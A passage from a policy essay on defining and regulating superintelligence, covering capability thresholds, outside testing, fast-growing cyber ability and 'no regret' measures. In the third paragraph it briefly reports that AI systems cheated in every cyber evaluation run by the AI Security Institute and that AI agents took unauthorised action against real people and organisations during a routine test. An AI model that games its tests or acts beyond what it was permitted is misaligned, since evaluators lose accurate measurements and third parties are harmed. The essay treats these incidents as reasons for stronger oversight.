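| Useful on any timeline | Incident reporting, outside testing, better security | Only which companies, systems and events it covers |

If superintelligence is far off, a strictly worded ban on it would burden few people now, because it would forbid nothing that anyone can yet do. It would also achieve little in the meantime, and its wording would have to remain suitable through decades of changes that its drafters cannot foresee. Widening the definition to make the ban effective sooner would immediately increase the burden. Such a ban would also meet two of Narayanan and Kapoor's three criteria for an "extraordinary" intervention, because it would restrict people before any harm had occurred and would fall on developers rather than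 on those who misuse their products. A ban passed by Congress would not meet the third criterion, which is bypassing the normal process of government.

Companies already use capability thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is defined without reference to AGI. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-protected) real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. While still assessing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it strengthened its safeguards. Acting when danger cannot be ruled out provides a safety margin without stretching the definition. Words such as "many" and "hardened" still leave room for argument, and OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and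 judged the result itself. The AI Security Institute found that its own results support the Critical rating, which is valuable partly because the finding comes from outside the company.

Measuring an ability is harder than naming it. The AI Security Institute has found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a threshold has to state how much a model may use during the test. In July it reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. It also disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test, so testing itself requires strong security. A threshold also can't protect against an ability that nobody thought to list.

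Abilities can also outgrow a test between reviews. The institute measures cyber ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by almost 6. The next models exceeded even the faster trend. Tests fixed in law for five years would soon measure the wrong thing, so it is better for the law to name the ability and let a technical body update the test.

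Measures that help on any timeline depend least on the definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "no regret" policies, and they include reporting of AI incidents, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. In the model, these measures bring some benefit even when p is zero, because today's systems fail and people misuse them. Opponents can also support them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", yet accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because abnormal AI makes strong defences even more necessary. This agreement has not been enough to produce federal law, though California and New York have done more. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2026 that Washington had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety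 research, which both camps favour.

The definitions matter again when a policy would help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage competition and the release of open models, which would spread defensive tools widely if AI is a normal technology. They acknowledge that the same policy could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government therefore needs to decide in advance what would make it do so, and a capability threshold can serve as the signal. For open models, the signal has to come before release, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.
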